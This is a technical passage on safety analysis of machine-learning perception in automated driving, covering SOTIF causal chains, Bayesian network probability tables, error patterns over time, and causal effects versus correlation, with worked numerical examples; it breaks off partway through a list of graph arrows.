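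A network can also rely on incidental features. If most cyclists in the training images ride on red cycle lanes, the network may learn to associate the red surface with cyclists. It may then report a cyclist on an empty cycle lane or miss one on grey asphalt. Burton traces some false positives in pedestrian detection to such spurious correlations. Weak robustness is a different problem, in which a slight change to the input, such as sensor noise, drastically changes the output. Engineers can measure robustness by altering an image in small steps until the output becomes wrong.

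The specification can be incomplete even when the data are good. Burton's example is the requirement to "detect a pedestrian in the road". Developers still have to decide who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and level of occlusion the system must detect them, and how many consecutive errors it can tolerate.

The same error may therefore call for different measures, depending on its cause. In Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector, missed pedestrians can result from poor generalisation, which developers address with a balanced training set and a comparison with other sensor data. They can also result from weak robustness, which calls for adversarial training, in which inputs are altered to provoke errors. Werling and colleagues separate machine learning from other technology only where necessary, and found their statistical methods largely applicable to both. That is reasonable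 for estimating an error rate, since a missed pedestrian counts the same whatever the cause, but engineers need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

### Burton's condition for acceptable safety

Burton also states formally what developers have to show. Let I be the set of all possible inputs and M(i) the output of the machine-learning system for input i, including any post-processing. A(i) means that the input meets the assumptions about the system's surroundings and technical context. G(i, M(i)) means that the output meets the guarantees that safety requires. The safety contract is then:

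for all i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

In the pedestrian example, the guarantee is that the system correctly detects each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, accurately enough to avoid collisions. The application determines N and the other limits.

Nobody can prove this contract for every image a camera might take, so Burton replaces it with a condition on probabilities. P(i) is the probability of input i in the ODD, and AC is the acceptance criterion, here the lowest tolerable probability that the system meets its guarantees:

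[sum of P(i) over inputs with A and G] / [sum of P(i) over inputs with A] ≥ AC

Engineers do not know P(i) for real traffic either. They test a sample and calculate the measured failure rate λ:

λ = (number of inputs that meet A but violate G) / (number of inputs that meet A)

The system passes if 1 − λ ≥ AC. The count gives every test input the same weight, so the mix of test inputs has to resemble the mix in the ODD. The detector from the first section misses 10% of cyclists in low sun and 1% otherwise. If the criterion is 98% and 5% of the test images have low sun, λ is 1.45% and the detector passes. If half of the images have low sun, λ is 5.5% and it fails. Developers may fill a training set with difficult cases, but if they do the same with a test set, they have to reweight the results before comparing them with the criterion.

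A direct count is rarely enough to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Burton therefore combines evidence about several properties of the model, such as its robustness and the distribution of its errors. For each property k, a measured value E must reach a validation target VT. The share of the related errors that the system detects in operation, OT, must also reach a required level DC:

(E₁ ≥ VT₁ and OT₁ ≥ DC₁) and … and (Eₙ ≥ VTₙ and OTₙ ≥ DCₙ) ⇒ind 1 − λ ≥ AC

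The label "ind" marks an inductive inference, in which the evidence supports the conclusion without proving it. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" that developers should keep as small as possible. If the evidence is too weak, they change the data, the model or the permitted operating conditions and repeat the cycle.

Burton's model orders causes and effects but does not assign probabilities to the links between them. The pedestrian example contains no measurements, so it cannot show how much a better robustness score would reduce the number of missed pedestrians. Burton expects engineers to establish such relationships through judgement and statistical studies.

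### A separate node for the insufficiency

In the causal chains of both Burton and ISO 21448, an insufficiency becomes active between the triggering condition and the error. Fault trees for SOTIF often represent this activation as a separate event. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) start from such a tree but omit the event from their causal Bayesian network.

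Gansch and colleagues use the example of a perception system with two sensors. In the fault tree, an object's small size or its occlusion activates an insufficiency of the first sensor, which then misses the object. In the network, arrows run directly from size and occlusion to the sensor's result, and the sensor's conditional probability table describes their effect. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the sensor misses 0.5% of normal-sized objects in full view and 4.95% of small objects that are largely hidden. They argue that the nodes they removed "do not represent actual causal artifacts" and only help a fault tree express probabilities.

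A good statistical reason to leave these nodes out is that engineers may be unable to estimate their probabilities from the data. Suppose again that a detector misses 10% of cyclists in low sun, and only when its insufficiency is active. Low sun might activate the insufficiency in 20% of encounters, with a miss in half of those, or in 40%, with a miss in a quarter. Engineers who record only the weather and the misses cannot tell these cases apart, because their data give only the product of the two probabilities, which is 10% in both.

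The node is more useful if it stands for something engineers can measure separately, such as the contrast between the cyclist and the background. A later section describes an optical model that uses contrast and sharpness in this way. With contrast in the graph, engineers can see that low sun and fog affect the detector through the same weakness. They can also estimate the effect of a condition missing from their test data if they know how it changes contrast and it affects the detector only through contrast.

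Retraining acts on the weakness itself, not only on its activation. In the network of Gansch and colleagues, retraining means replacing the sensor's whole table, since the graph has no variable for it. A node for the weakness, "poor recognition of low-contrast outlines", with an arrow from the gap in the training data, would show why more low-sun images might help. An engineer could then represent successful retraining as an intervention that sets this node to "absent".

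This intervention can be misleading, however, because retraining changes the entire network and may make the detector worse in conditions that caused no problems before. A node for low-contrast outlines would show only the intended improvement. It is safer to use a node for the detector's version, with an arrow to the detector's result. The result's table then has a full set of rows for each version, filled in from tests. A later section covers how much a given improvement reduces the risk.

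If a detector will not change, including its insufficiency in its probability table loses little and avoids numbers that nobody can check. A separate node is worth adding if engineers can quantify the insufficiency or plan a measure that acts on it, or if two detectors share a weakness, perhaps because developers trained both on the same incomplete data. Without a common node or an arrow between the detectors, the network would treat their errors as independent given the road conditions.

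### Errors over time

All these tables treat a miss as a single event, although a camera takes many images as the car approaches an object. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, add time to the chain in ISO 21448 with their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM), which describes sequences of errors. Missing the object in one image may delay braking slightly, and the car can compensate by braking harder, but a long run of misses may leave too little distance to brake. A *hazardous error pattern* specifies which errors, of what size and duration, can cause hazardous behaviour.

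STEAM also sorts scenario conditions by what they affect. If the car uses a camera, the colour of an obstacle affects only the image, while the friction of the road affects only whether the car can stop in time. The presence of the obstacle affects both. In a causal graph, colour would have an arrow to the detector's errors, friction would have one to the outcome, and the obstacle's presence would have arrows to both.

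The companion method, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE), works backwards from hazardous behaviour of the vehicle to error patterns in its components. Czarnecki and Kuwajima demonstrate it with a car that travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead and should stop 5 metres behind it. At speed v and distance d from the vehicle, the car needs this deceleration:

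a = v² / (2(d − 5))

At the start, this is 15² / (2 × 112.5) = 1 m/s², which is gentle braking. The stop takes 15 seconds, or 150 steps of 0.1 seconds. The car can brake at up to 8 m/s². If it loses sight of the vehicle ahead, it stops braking and accelerates at 1 m/s² until it is back at 15 m/s.

An early interruption does little harm. In one run, the car stops braking for 1.9 seconds soon after the start, and afterwards it needs to brake at 2 m/s² instead of 1. According to the model's equations, the worst moment comes near the end, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is 8.2 metres from the vehicle ahead. In 1.97 seconds without braking, the car speeds up to 4.5 m/s and covers 6.9 metres. Full braking then takes the remaining 1.3 metres, so the car just touches the vehicle. No shorter interruption can cause a collision, even if it is split into several parts, because a single interruption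 of the same total length can always do at least as much harm.

Longer interruptions allow faster impacts. The table gives the worst case for each duration, using the severity classes of ISO 26262, which run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).

| Total time without braking | Highest impact speed | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
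| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The first limit of 1.97 seconds contains 19 complete steps. If the car fails to brake in fewer than 19 of the 150 steps, it cannot collide for this reason. MoSAFE traces this limit back through the components. The planner interrupts braking exactly when the tracker reports no object, so the same limit applies to the tracker. The tracker keeps an object on its list until the detector has missed it several times in a row, so it can compensate for some of the detector's misses but never adds any. Fewer than 19 detector misses in 150 images therefore also rule out such a collision. More misses do not necessarily cause a collision, because the tracker may bridge scattered misses and the car can make up for early ones.

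In a causal graph, the node "detector misses the vehicle" becomes "detector misses the vehicle in at least 19 of 150 images". The probability of this event cannot be calculated from the average miss rate alone. Suppose a detector misses the vehicle in 1% of all images. If the misses are independent, the probability of 19 or more in one approach is less than one in a trillion. If the detector instead misses the vehicle in every image of one approach out of 100 and in none of the others, the average is still 1%, but the probability is one in 100. A condition that lasts for the whole approach, such as low sun, makes long runs of misses more likely.

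Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method with a complete driving system in a detailed simulator. They adjusted the model to this system, which stops within 56 images in the simulated scenario. The model predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe, nine of which the tracker would bridge. They then simulated sequences of 23 to 27 consecutive misses at the moment the model identified as worst, 100 times each. The car never collided with 23 misses, collided in 17% of simulations with 24, and always collided with 27. The prediction was conservative, mainly because the real software accelerated less during the interruption than the model assumed.

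They propose limiting the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 images. This removes the margin between the model's 16 and the simulator's 23. In addition, 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. They also simulated only unbroken runs of misses and relied on the model to claim that scattered misses are less dangerous. The check took seven and a half hours on one desktop computer, far less than a blind search through random error sequences would have taken.

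MoSAFE traces causes only as far as the neural network and does not explain why the detector misses the vehicle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima instead use tests to estimate the probability that the network produces the hazardous pattern in each combination of conditions, and multiply it by how often that combination occurs. As a hypothetical example, if a car approaches a stationary vehicle in low sun once every 1,000 km and the pattern appears in one of 10,000 such approaches, the pattern occurs once every 10 million km.

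Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that safety assurance does not require engineers to identify triggering conditions, and that doing so may be impossible. A detector may miss an object because of the image's background, or because of a kind of noise that nobody can describe. To prove the cause, engineers might need a second image that differs only in this respect, which they often cannot produce. This is a serious objection to detailed causal graphs of perception. But the detector's error rates describe a fixed detector under a known mix of conditions. They do not predict what will happen if engineers shade the camera or retrain the network, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that knowing the causal link can help to correct an insufficiency.

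The backward analysis also requires components to exchange signals that engineers can interpret, such as a list of objects. Some newer driving systems consist mainly of neural networks that pass each other learned numerical representations. Engineers can decode these only in part, so they cannot specify what counts as a missed object at each interface. Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave such systems to future work.

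## Estimating the probabilities and finding missing triggering conditions

The two-node network in the first section assumed that a detector misses 10% of cyclists in low sun and 1% otherwise. For a real detector, engineers have to find such a number for every row of every table, and the most direct way is to count. Let M[u] be the number of recorded cases in which the direct causes have the combination of states u. Let M[u, x] be the number of these cases in which the variable itself has the state x. The entry in the table is then:

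θ = M[u, x] / M[u]

If the recordings contain 400 cyclists in low sun and the detector misses 40 of them, the entry is 10%. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the recorded data most probable.

### Counting labelled recordings

To count misses, engineers need a record of what was really on the road (the ground truth) and a label for every cause in the row. Labelling by hand is slow and expensive. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) uses software to generate the labels and then corrects for the wrong ones. People check 60 samples for each attribute to estimate how often the label is right. Suppose 80% of the images labelled "dark" really are dark, and the detector fails on 9% of those labelled images and on 5% of images that are not dark. Its true failure rate in the dark is then (9% − 0.2 × 5%)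 / 0.8 = 10%. With only 60 samples, the 80% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but the result still stays between 9.4% and 10.7%. A bigger problem is that the correction assumes labelling errors are unrelated to detection errors, when a murky image may cause both.

Some labels are missing. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) lists several remedies. Expectation maximisation fills the gaps with the network's predictions and re-estimates the tables. A more cautious method gives a range of probabilities. If the detector misses 10 of 100 cyclists and nobody recorded the outcome for 20 more, the miss rate is between 10/120 (8%) and 30/120 (25%).

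The mix of recordings matters less here than in Burton's test of a detector's overall failure rate. Koopmann and colleagues (2022) note that the data need not match how often each combination of conditions occurs in real traffic, as long as there are enough cases of every combination. Engineers can therefore record far more low sun than a normal year contains and take its real frequency from weather records. But they must not select recordings by outcome. If a car saves a recording only when its driver has to brake, the share of misses in every row will be too high.

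### How quickly the rows empty

Gansch and colleagues' two-sensor network shows how much data a probability table needs. They constructed the network's probabilities and published all of them, so one can calculate how many cases each row would receive. Suppose engineers have 10,000 labelled objects distributed according to those probabilities. The first sensor's direct causes are size and occlusion. The last two lines of the table below assume that engineers add traffic density and distance to these causes and that the miss rate stays at 2.5%.

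| Causes in the sensor's table | Rows | Example of a row | Objects in that row | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 | Large | 4,000 | 25 |
| + occlusion | 9 | + largely hidden | 104 | 2.6 |
| + traffic density | 27 | + low traffic | 12 | 0.3 |
| + distance | 54 | + far away | 4 | 0.1 |

If the true miss rate is 2.5%, a row with 12 objects has a 74% chance of containing no misses. The count is then 0 out of 12, and the network would assign a probability of zero to a miss in these conditions.

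Coarser states help with this but lose information. If engineers merge "partly hidden" and "largely hidden", the row for large objects grows from 104 to about 1,850 objects, with 20 expected misses and a miss rate of 1.1%. That estimate is much more stable, but it no longer shows that the sensor misses 1% of partly hidden objects and 2.5% of largely hidden ones. The merged rate also depends on where the engineers recorded the data. In a city where half of these objects are largely hidden, it would be 1.75% for the same sensor.

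Engineers can fit a curve to a quantity such as distance instead of dividing it into states. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) does this for camera-based detectors with recordings from clear daylight, rainy daylight, and rainy nights with and without streetlights. It estimates the average and spread of a detection score at each distance, then uses them to find the greatest distance at which the score reliably stays above a threshold. The spread also changed with distance, so a single average for "far away" would not show how much the detector's scores vary there. A smooth curve needs fewer data than many separate rows, but it can miss an abrupt drop in performance.

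### Simulation, physics and expert judgement

Engineers can also produce rare conditions themselves. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varies cloud, rain, fog, the angle of the sun and occlusion while a car approaches a stop sign. The average confidence of a group of networks has to exceed 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance of 25.55 metres. In ideal conditions the networks reached this threshold well in advance, but their performance fell significantly in some of the other conditions. Engineers can use such a threshold to convert a continuous confidence value into two states they can count, "recognised in time" and "recognised too late".

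A simulator can generate as many cases as engineers want for any row. But if its glare looks different from real glare, more runs make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Koopmann and colleagues consider showing that a simulation is valid for a given context an open problem. They therefore want to use real data to build and check the causal model, and would use simulation afterwards to test safety measures.

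Physical models need little data because one formula can fill in many rows of a probability table. In fog, the contrast between an object and its background falls exponentially with distance, and meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a cyclist 50 metres away therefore keeps about 22% (√0.05) of the contrast. The formula also works for fog that nobody has recorded. It does not predict how a neural network responds to 22% of the normal contrast, so engineers still have to measure that response.

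Experts can estimate the probabilities before any of this is available. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the graph and to take the probabilities from data, because experts' probability estimates are prone to bias. An engineer who remembers one spectacular failure in a tunnel may overestimate the danger of tunnels, and few people have an intuition for the difference between one miss in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Experts would also have to fill in all 54 rows of the last table above. Techniques such as ranked nodes reduce this work by deriving the whole table from a few judgements about how strongly each cause affects the result. However, these techniques assume a regular pattern, so they can miss an effect that appears only when two particular conditions coincide.

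Bayesian estimation combines expert opinion with observed data. Suppose an expert expects a miss rate of 5% and the team gives this opinion the weight of 40 observed objects, or two misses in 40. If the data contain no misses in 12 real objects, the combined estimate is 2/52, or 3.8%, whereas the data alone would give an implausible zero. In a row with only four real objects, nearly the whole estimate comes from the expert, and the team should record this so that nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

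### The lidar study

In SOTIF work, combining an expert's graph with probability tables counted from data began with a group around the car supplier Bosch. In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (first presented in 2021), Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) applied this method to a neural network that detects cars with lidar. Their test vehicle had four lidar sensors on the corners of its roof and drove mostly on motorways. They report around 20,000 labelled instances, but a later breakdown by road type adds up to 200,508 points, of which only 863 come from urban roads.

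Two lidar experts helped build the graph, which has seven variables. Weather influences the state of the road and the illumination, which both influence reflections. Reflections, occlusion and truncation influence whether the detector misses a car. A truncated car lies partly outside the sensor's field of view. The team counted a miss whenever a car in the ground truth had no detection at a matching position, and considered cars up to 140 metres away lengthwise and 50 metres sideways.

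Because performance depends on where the other car is, they divided this area into 140 cells of 20 by 10 metres and learned separate tables for each. Occlusion has four states, and truncation and reflection have two each, so the table for misses has 16 rows per cell and 2,240 in total. Even 200,000 points would average only about 90 per row, and the points were spread very unevenly. For fully visible cars, some cells had a miss rate of zero while their neighbours had clearly higher rates. The experts asked for more data there.

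The detector worked best close to the vehicle and missed largely hidden cars much more often than fully visible ones. Rain made a slight difference, which Adee attributes to the rain in the recordings being light. The team then used the model to predict misses in test data from one known factor at a time. It was right in 72% of cases using occlusion and in 75% to 76% using weather, road condition or reflection. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that always predicts the more common outcome can also be right most of the time.

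### Testing for a missing condition

The first study treated the experts' graph as correct. In the follow-up the same year, Adee and Gansch tested that assumption by searching for scenes that fit the learned tables badly. They adapted a statistical test from anomaly detection research.

The team randomly assigns 80% of the data to training and 20% to testing, and learns the tables from the training data without dividing them into cells. Each car, in both sets, then receives the probability that the table gives to what actually happened to it. If the detector misses a fully visible car, for example, this probability is low. For every car in the test data, the team counts how many of the M training cases have a lower probability (L) and how many have the same one (E). The result is a range of p-values, which measure how unusual the case is:

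from L / (M + 1) to (L + E + 1) / (M + 1)

Suppose that of 999 training cases, 30 have a lower probability than the car and 39 have the same probability. The range then runs from 3% to 7%. The team chose a significance level of 5%, the usual level in earlier work. Half of the range is below that level, so the car counts as 0.5. It would count as 1 if the whole range were below 5% and as 0 if the whole range were above it.

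The team adds up these values for all the cars in a scene and flags the scene if the total exceeds 5% of the number of cars. With 20 cars the limit is 1, so three misses worth 0.5 each are enough to flag the scene. Even if the table were correct, the average total would be about equal to this limit, so some scenes would exceed it by chance.

On average, the test flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to review. The experts reviewed the random splits with the most flagged scenes. In the test for misses, they named a possible new triggering condition in 33 of 62 scenes and attributed the other 29 to chance. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) 11 times, and road type 7 times. Rarer suggestions included cars loaded on a trailer and a neighbouring lane at a different height. In eight cases they suspected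 errors in the ground truth.

The team had labels for traffic density, vehicle activity and road type, so it could add these to the graph, relearn the tables and repeat the test. It also tried removing truncation. If a change improves the graph, the number of flagged scenes should fall.

| Change to the graph | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density influences misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
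| Traffic density influences occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density influences reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Road type influences misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity influences misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation no longer influences misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

Traffic density was therefore added to the graph as a common cause of occlusion and misses. In one grid cell, the detector missed 79% of largely hidden cars in the recordings. Adee's thesis calculates that it would miss 95% if the cars were hidden by intervention, which removes the influence of traffic density on occlusion. An engineer who applied an 80% limit to the recordings alone would have accepted this cell. The next section explains how the two numbers can differ.

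The retest is reasonable evidence that traffic density belongs in the graph. A larger table does not automatically reduce the number of flagged scenes, since adding vehicle activity, which also has four states, increased it. But the team retested the condition on the same recordings where the experts had found it. The random split also puts scenes from the same drive into both training and test data, which Adee and Gansch acknowledge makes the two sets highly correlated. Testing on new drives would provide stronger evidence. It would also help to mix randomly chosen scenes among the flagged ones, because experts may see dense traffic in many scenes where it has nothing to do with a miss.

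Later research has developed parts of the method. Gansch and colleagues kept the expert graph, with tables learned from data, and added measures of causal effect. Their 2025 example uses constructed data, and they name validation on a real system as the next step. Work on image recognition has automated the search for groups of failures. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses* ranks combinations of known attributes by their error rate. *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups errors by recognisable concepts and aims for groups that each have a single underlying problem. It argues that a broad group can hide several problems. Among blond men, for instance, a network may have separate weaknesses for young men and for men with rosy cheeks. In traffic, "night" could hide one problem with wet roads and another with unlit ones.

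### Randomness, lack of data and missing variables

The experts had to decide whether a flagged scene was a coincidence or a sign of a new triggering condition. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that can explain such a scene. It illustrates them with a universe of two planets, in which an observer records how often each planet appears in each region of space.

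Even with perfect probabilities, the observer cannot tell from this model where a planet will be at a given moment. This randomness is called aleatory uncertainty, and Werling and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who unexpectedly appears in the lane. The observer also has only a limited number of sightings, so the estimated probabilities differ from the true ones. This lack of data is epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks with every observation. There may also be a third planet that nobody knows about, which Gansch and Adee call ontological uncertainty. More sightings of the two known planets do not remove it, because the observer has to change the model.

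What counts as random depends on the model. Newton's laws predict the positions of the two planets exactly, while the table of frequencies gives only probabilities. Similarly, suppose a detector misses 2% of fully visible cars. Cars on trailers make up 4% of fully visible cars, and the detector misses half of these but none of the others. If the graph doesn't include trailers, the misses look random, and a million more recordings would confirm the 2% without revealing the cause.

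The p-value test can detect this kind of missing variable because it adds up the results for a whole scene. If each of 20 cars independently had a 2% chance of being missed, fewer than 1% of scenes would contain three or more misses, but a trailer carrying six cars causes three misses on average in a single scene.

The test alone cannot identify the kind of uncertainty. A scene may be unusual by chance, because the model lacks a variable, or because a row of the table was badly estimated. For example, if a row's 12 training cases happened to contain no misses, the table gives a miss a probability of zero. Engineers can tell these explanations apart by collecting more data for the same row. If the row was badly estimated, the new data correct it and similar scenes no longer stand out. Flagged scenes that keep appearing and have something in common point to a missing variable, since scenes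 flagged by chance share nothing in particular.

Gansch and Adee also propose including the uncertainty in the tables. In their example, a camera classifies cars and pedestrians. When the object is a car, the output is "car" with a probability of 90%. Another 5% is assigned to "car or pedestrian" because the engineers do not know how to divide it between the outputs "car" and "pedestrian", so the probability of a correct classification lies between 90% and 95%. They also assign a probability of 10% to encountering an object that is neither a car nor a pedestrian. More tests can reduce the 5%, but the 10% is a judgement, because nobody can count objects of an unknown kind in advance. Gansch and Adee recommend observing vehicles in operation to find such objects.

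### Comparing a whole graph with data

Koopmann and colleagues propose checks that compare the model with a data set as a whole. They want to know whether the graph explains how a phenomenon such as heavy rain comes about before anyone uses it to calculate the effects of that phenomenon. Their simplest indicator, ρ₁, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the phenomenon's distribution in the model (P) and in reality (R):

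ρ₁ = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / R(x))

ρ₁ is zero if the model's distribution matches the real one and positive otherwise, but it considers only how often heavy rain occurs overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rains heavily on 16% of summer drives and 4% of winter drives, and that both seasons are equally common. An expert forgets the arrow from season to rain and enters 10% for the whole year. Heavy rain is then equally frequent in the model and in reality, so ρ₁ is zero. The divergence is 0.024 if it is calculated separately for each season and then averaged.

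In their own heavy-rain example, described in the second section, ρ₁ is also zero. A second indicator, ρ₂, includes the dependencies between the variables and comes to 0.0141. Even ρ₂ does not always reveal a reversed arrow, since reversing an arrow may leave every probability unchanged.

The indicator ρ₃ therefore compares causal influence. A variable's causal influence is how much the joint distribution changes if one cuts the arrows leaving the variable and feeds their targets random values drawn from the variable's usual distribution. Koopmann and colleagues calculate each variable's influence once from real data and once from the model. The indicator is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is 0.0181 in the example. Calculating influence from real data also requires a graph, so ρ₃ alone cannot determine the direction of an arrow.

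There is no scale for judging whether 0.0181 is a high value, and gaps in the data raise the indicators even if the graph is right. Koopmann and colleagues suggest turning the indicators into statistical tests but leave the thresholds for rejecting a graph to later research. They recommend using the indicators to guide experts, not to decide automatically whether a model is good enough.

### Conditions that nobody has listed

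All these methods start from conditions that someone has already put into the graph. The model cannot give a probability for a condition it does not contain, which is a limitation because SOTIF is most concerned with unknown hazardous scenarios. But it does predict how often misses should occur under the known conditions, and engineers can look for missing conditions where these predictions fail. In the lidar study, this narrowed the search to a few per cent of the scenes and led the experts to a condition missing from their graph.

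Traffic density, however, is a weak example of an unknown condition, because it is an obvious candidate for anyone who thinks about occlusion and the data already contained labels for it. The study shows the method can recover a variable that experts left out. Cars on trailers and lanes of different heights are closer to real discoveries, but the team could not retest them without labels.

The method also requires the unknown condition to have left traces in the recordings, an assumption Adee's thesis states explicitly. If a condition occurs on average once every 100,000 km, 20,000 km of recordings have only an 18% chance of containing it. A weakness that affects all scenes equally also goes unnoticed, because it appears in the tables only as a higher miss rate. If the people who label the data overlook the same object as the detector, the miss is not recorded.

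A low number of flagged scenes is therefore evidence about the recorded conditions but provides little information about places or seasons without recordings. Engineers can record in new conditions before release and collect more data from vehicles in operation afterwards. A later section covers how they update the model with these data.

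## Why a causal effect differs from a correlation

In one grid cell of Adee's lidar study, the detector missed 79% of the largely hidden cars. From the same recordings, the causal model predicted that it would miss 95% of them if occlusion no longer depended on traffic density. The observed rate can reflect traffic density as well as occlusion, while the predicted rate is meant to isolate the effect of occlusion.

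### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

Most causal models in SOTIF work use computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory. According to Gansch and colleagues, Pearl distinguishes three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. The junction with the cyclist and the low sun can illustrate all three.

An engineer may ask how often the detector misses cyclists when the sun is low. This is a question about association, and counting recorded cases is enough to answer it. An engineer who wants to fit a shade to the camera needs to know how often the detector would miss cyclists with the shade in place, which is a question about an intervention. An accident investigator may ask whether the detector would have found a particular cyclist if the sun had been higher. This question is counterfactual because it concerns how a past event would have turned out under different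 conditions.

Counterfactual questions require the most information. In the two-node network, the detector misses 10% of cyclists in low sun and 1% otherwise. Out of 1,000 cyclists in low sun, it misses 100, and in better light it would have missed 10 of the same 1,000. The probability tables do not show whether those 10 are among the 100. Low sun made the difference in 90 of the 100 misses if all 10 are among them, and in all 100 if none are. The probability that the detector would have found a cyclist missed in low sun if the light had been better is therefore between 90% and 100%, and narrowing that range requires knowledge of the mechanism. The answer to a counterfactual question can also depend on other causes. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a set of test questions for driving models, includes the question of whether a car would still be driving the same way if the traffic light turned green.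 It would if a vehicle ahead were still holding it back.

Engineers who choose between designs mostly ask about interventions.

### The do-operator and the adjustment formula

Gansch and colleagues use the example of a camera-based detector whose miss rate depends on the weather and on luminance, the light intensity of the object. Weather also influences luminance, so it is a confounder. The joint probability of the three variables is:

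P(weather) × P(luminance | weather) × P(miss | luminance, weather)

The intervention do(luminance = high) cuts the arrow from weather to luminance. In the formula, the middle factor disappears, and luminance is "high" wherever else it occurs. The other two tables stay as they are. Adding up the result over all kinds of weather gives the adjustment formula, in which x is the value of the cause, y the outcome and z the state of the confounder:

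P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over all z

The ordinary conditional probability looks almost the same:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x), summed over all z

The conditional probability and the adjustment formula differ only in how they weight each kind of weather. The conditional probability uses that weather's share of the scenes with luminance x, while the adjustment formula uses its share of all scenes.

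### How weather reverses the ranking

The probabilities in the example are illustrative and do not come from a real detector. The share of bright scenes in the table below follows from the published values. Luminance is high in 55% of sunny scenes, 20% of rainy ones and 10% of snowy ones, so 40% of all scenes are bright, and 33% of all scenes are both bright and sunny.

| Weather | Share of all scenes | Share of bright scenes | Misses at low luminance | Misses at medium luminance | Misses at high luminance |
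|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 60% | 82.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Rain | 30% | 15.0% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Snow | 10% | 2.5% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 10.5% |

The miss rate among bright scenes uses the weights in the third column:

0.825 × 4.0% + 0.15 × 8.0% + 0.025 × 10.5% = 4.76%

Setting luminance to high leaves the weather unchanged, so the weights come from the second column:

0.60 × 4.0% + 0.30 × 8.0% + 0.10 × 10.5% = 5.85%

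The same calculations for the other levels give the following miss rates. The overall rate is 5.5%.

| Luminance | Observed at this level | Set to this level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

In the recordings, the detector misses the fewest objects at high luminance, but setting luminance to high would cause the most misses. Bright scenes have few misses because most of them are sunny, and the detector works well in sunny weather at any luminance. Dark scenes have more misses because 80% of them are rainy or snowy. Within each kind of weather, the detector misses fewer objects at medium luminance than at high, so medium is the better setting for any mix of sun, rain and snow. Statisticians call this reversal between the groups and the total Simpson's paradox.

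Different weights also explain the two numbers from the lidar study, where traffic density is the confounder. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the hidden cars are in dense traffic, and that the detector misses 74% of these and all of the hidden cars in light traffic. The observed miss rate is then 79%. If only 20% of *all* cars are in dense traffic, the adjusted rate is 95%. The adjusted rate can be unreliable when one group is small. If the recordings contain only five hidden cars in light traffic, the 95% depends almost entirely on those five.

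### What the reversal means for a design

Suppose the engineers add a processing step that changes the brightness of each image before it reaches the detector. If they rely on the correlation, they will brighten images, which raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66% in Gansch and colleagues' model. The published table omits scenes of medium luminance, but 5.66% is consistent with a step that brightens half of them. If the engineers rely on the effect of intervening, they will move images towards medium brightness. A step that darkens 40% of the bright images to medium and brightens 10% of the dark ones lowers the miss rate to 5.39%. Bringing every image to medium would lower it to 5.10%.

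These predictions assume that changing an image's brightness has the same effect as changing the light in the scene. But in a real camera, lighting interacts with the exposure settings and with later processing such as noise reduction, as Drenkow (2026) describes in *Causality Driven Audits of Model Robustness*. In poor light, for example, a long exposure can blur anything that moves, and brightening the image afterwards does not remove the blur. A more realistic graph would therefore need separate nodes for scene luminance, exposure and image brightness.

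For a software step like this, engineers can also intervene directly instead of using the adjustment formula. They can run the step on recorded images, pass the results to the detector and count the misses, without endangering anyone. They cannot rerun a recorded drive with different weather or a different road surface, so for those conditions they need either an experiment or the formula.

### Choosing the variables to adjust for

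The formula gives the causal effect only if engineers adjust for suitable variables. Under Pearl's back-door condition, a set of variables is suitable if it blocks every back-door path between the cause and the outcome and contains no effect of the cause. A back-door path starts with an arrow *into* the cause, as in luminance ← weather → miss, and can make the cause and the outcome correlate even if neither affects the other. Adjusting for contrast would be a mistake in this example because luminance affects the detector partly through contrast, and holding contrast fixed would hide that part of the effect.

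Holding a variable fixed usually blocks the paths that run through it. The exception is a variable at which two arrows of the path meet. It blocks the path as long as engineers leave it alone, and adjusting for it opens the path. The five-variable graph from Neurohr's slides contains such a case. With labels invented for illustration, its arrows are:

- road type and rain influence traffic density
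- road type and traffic density influence occlusion
- rain, traffic density and occlusion influence misses

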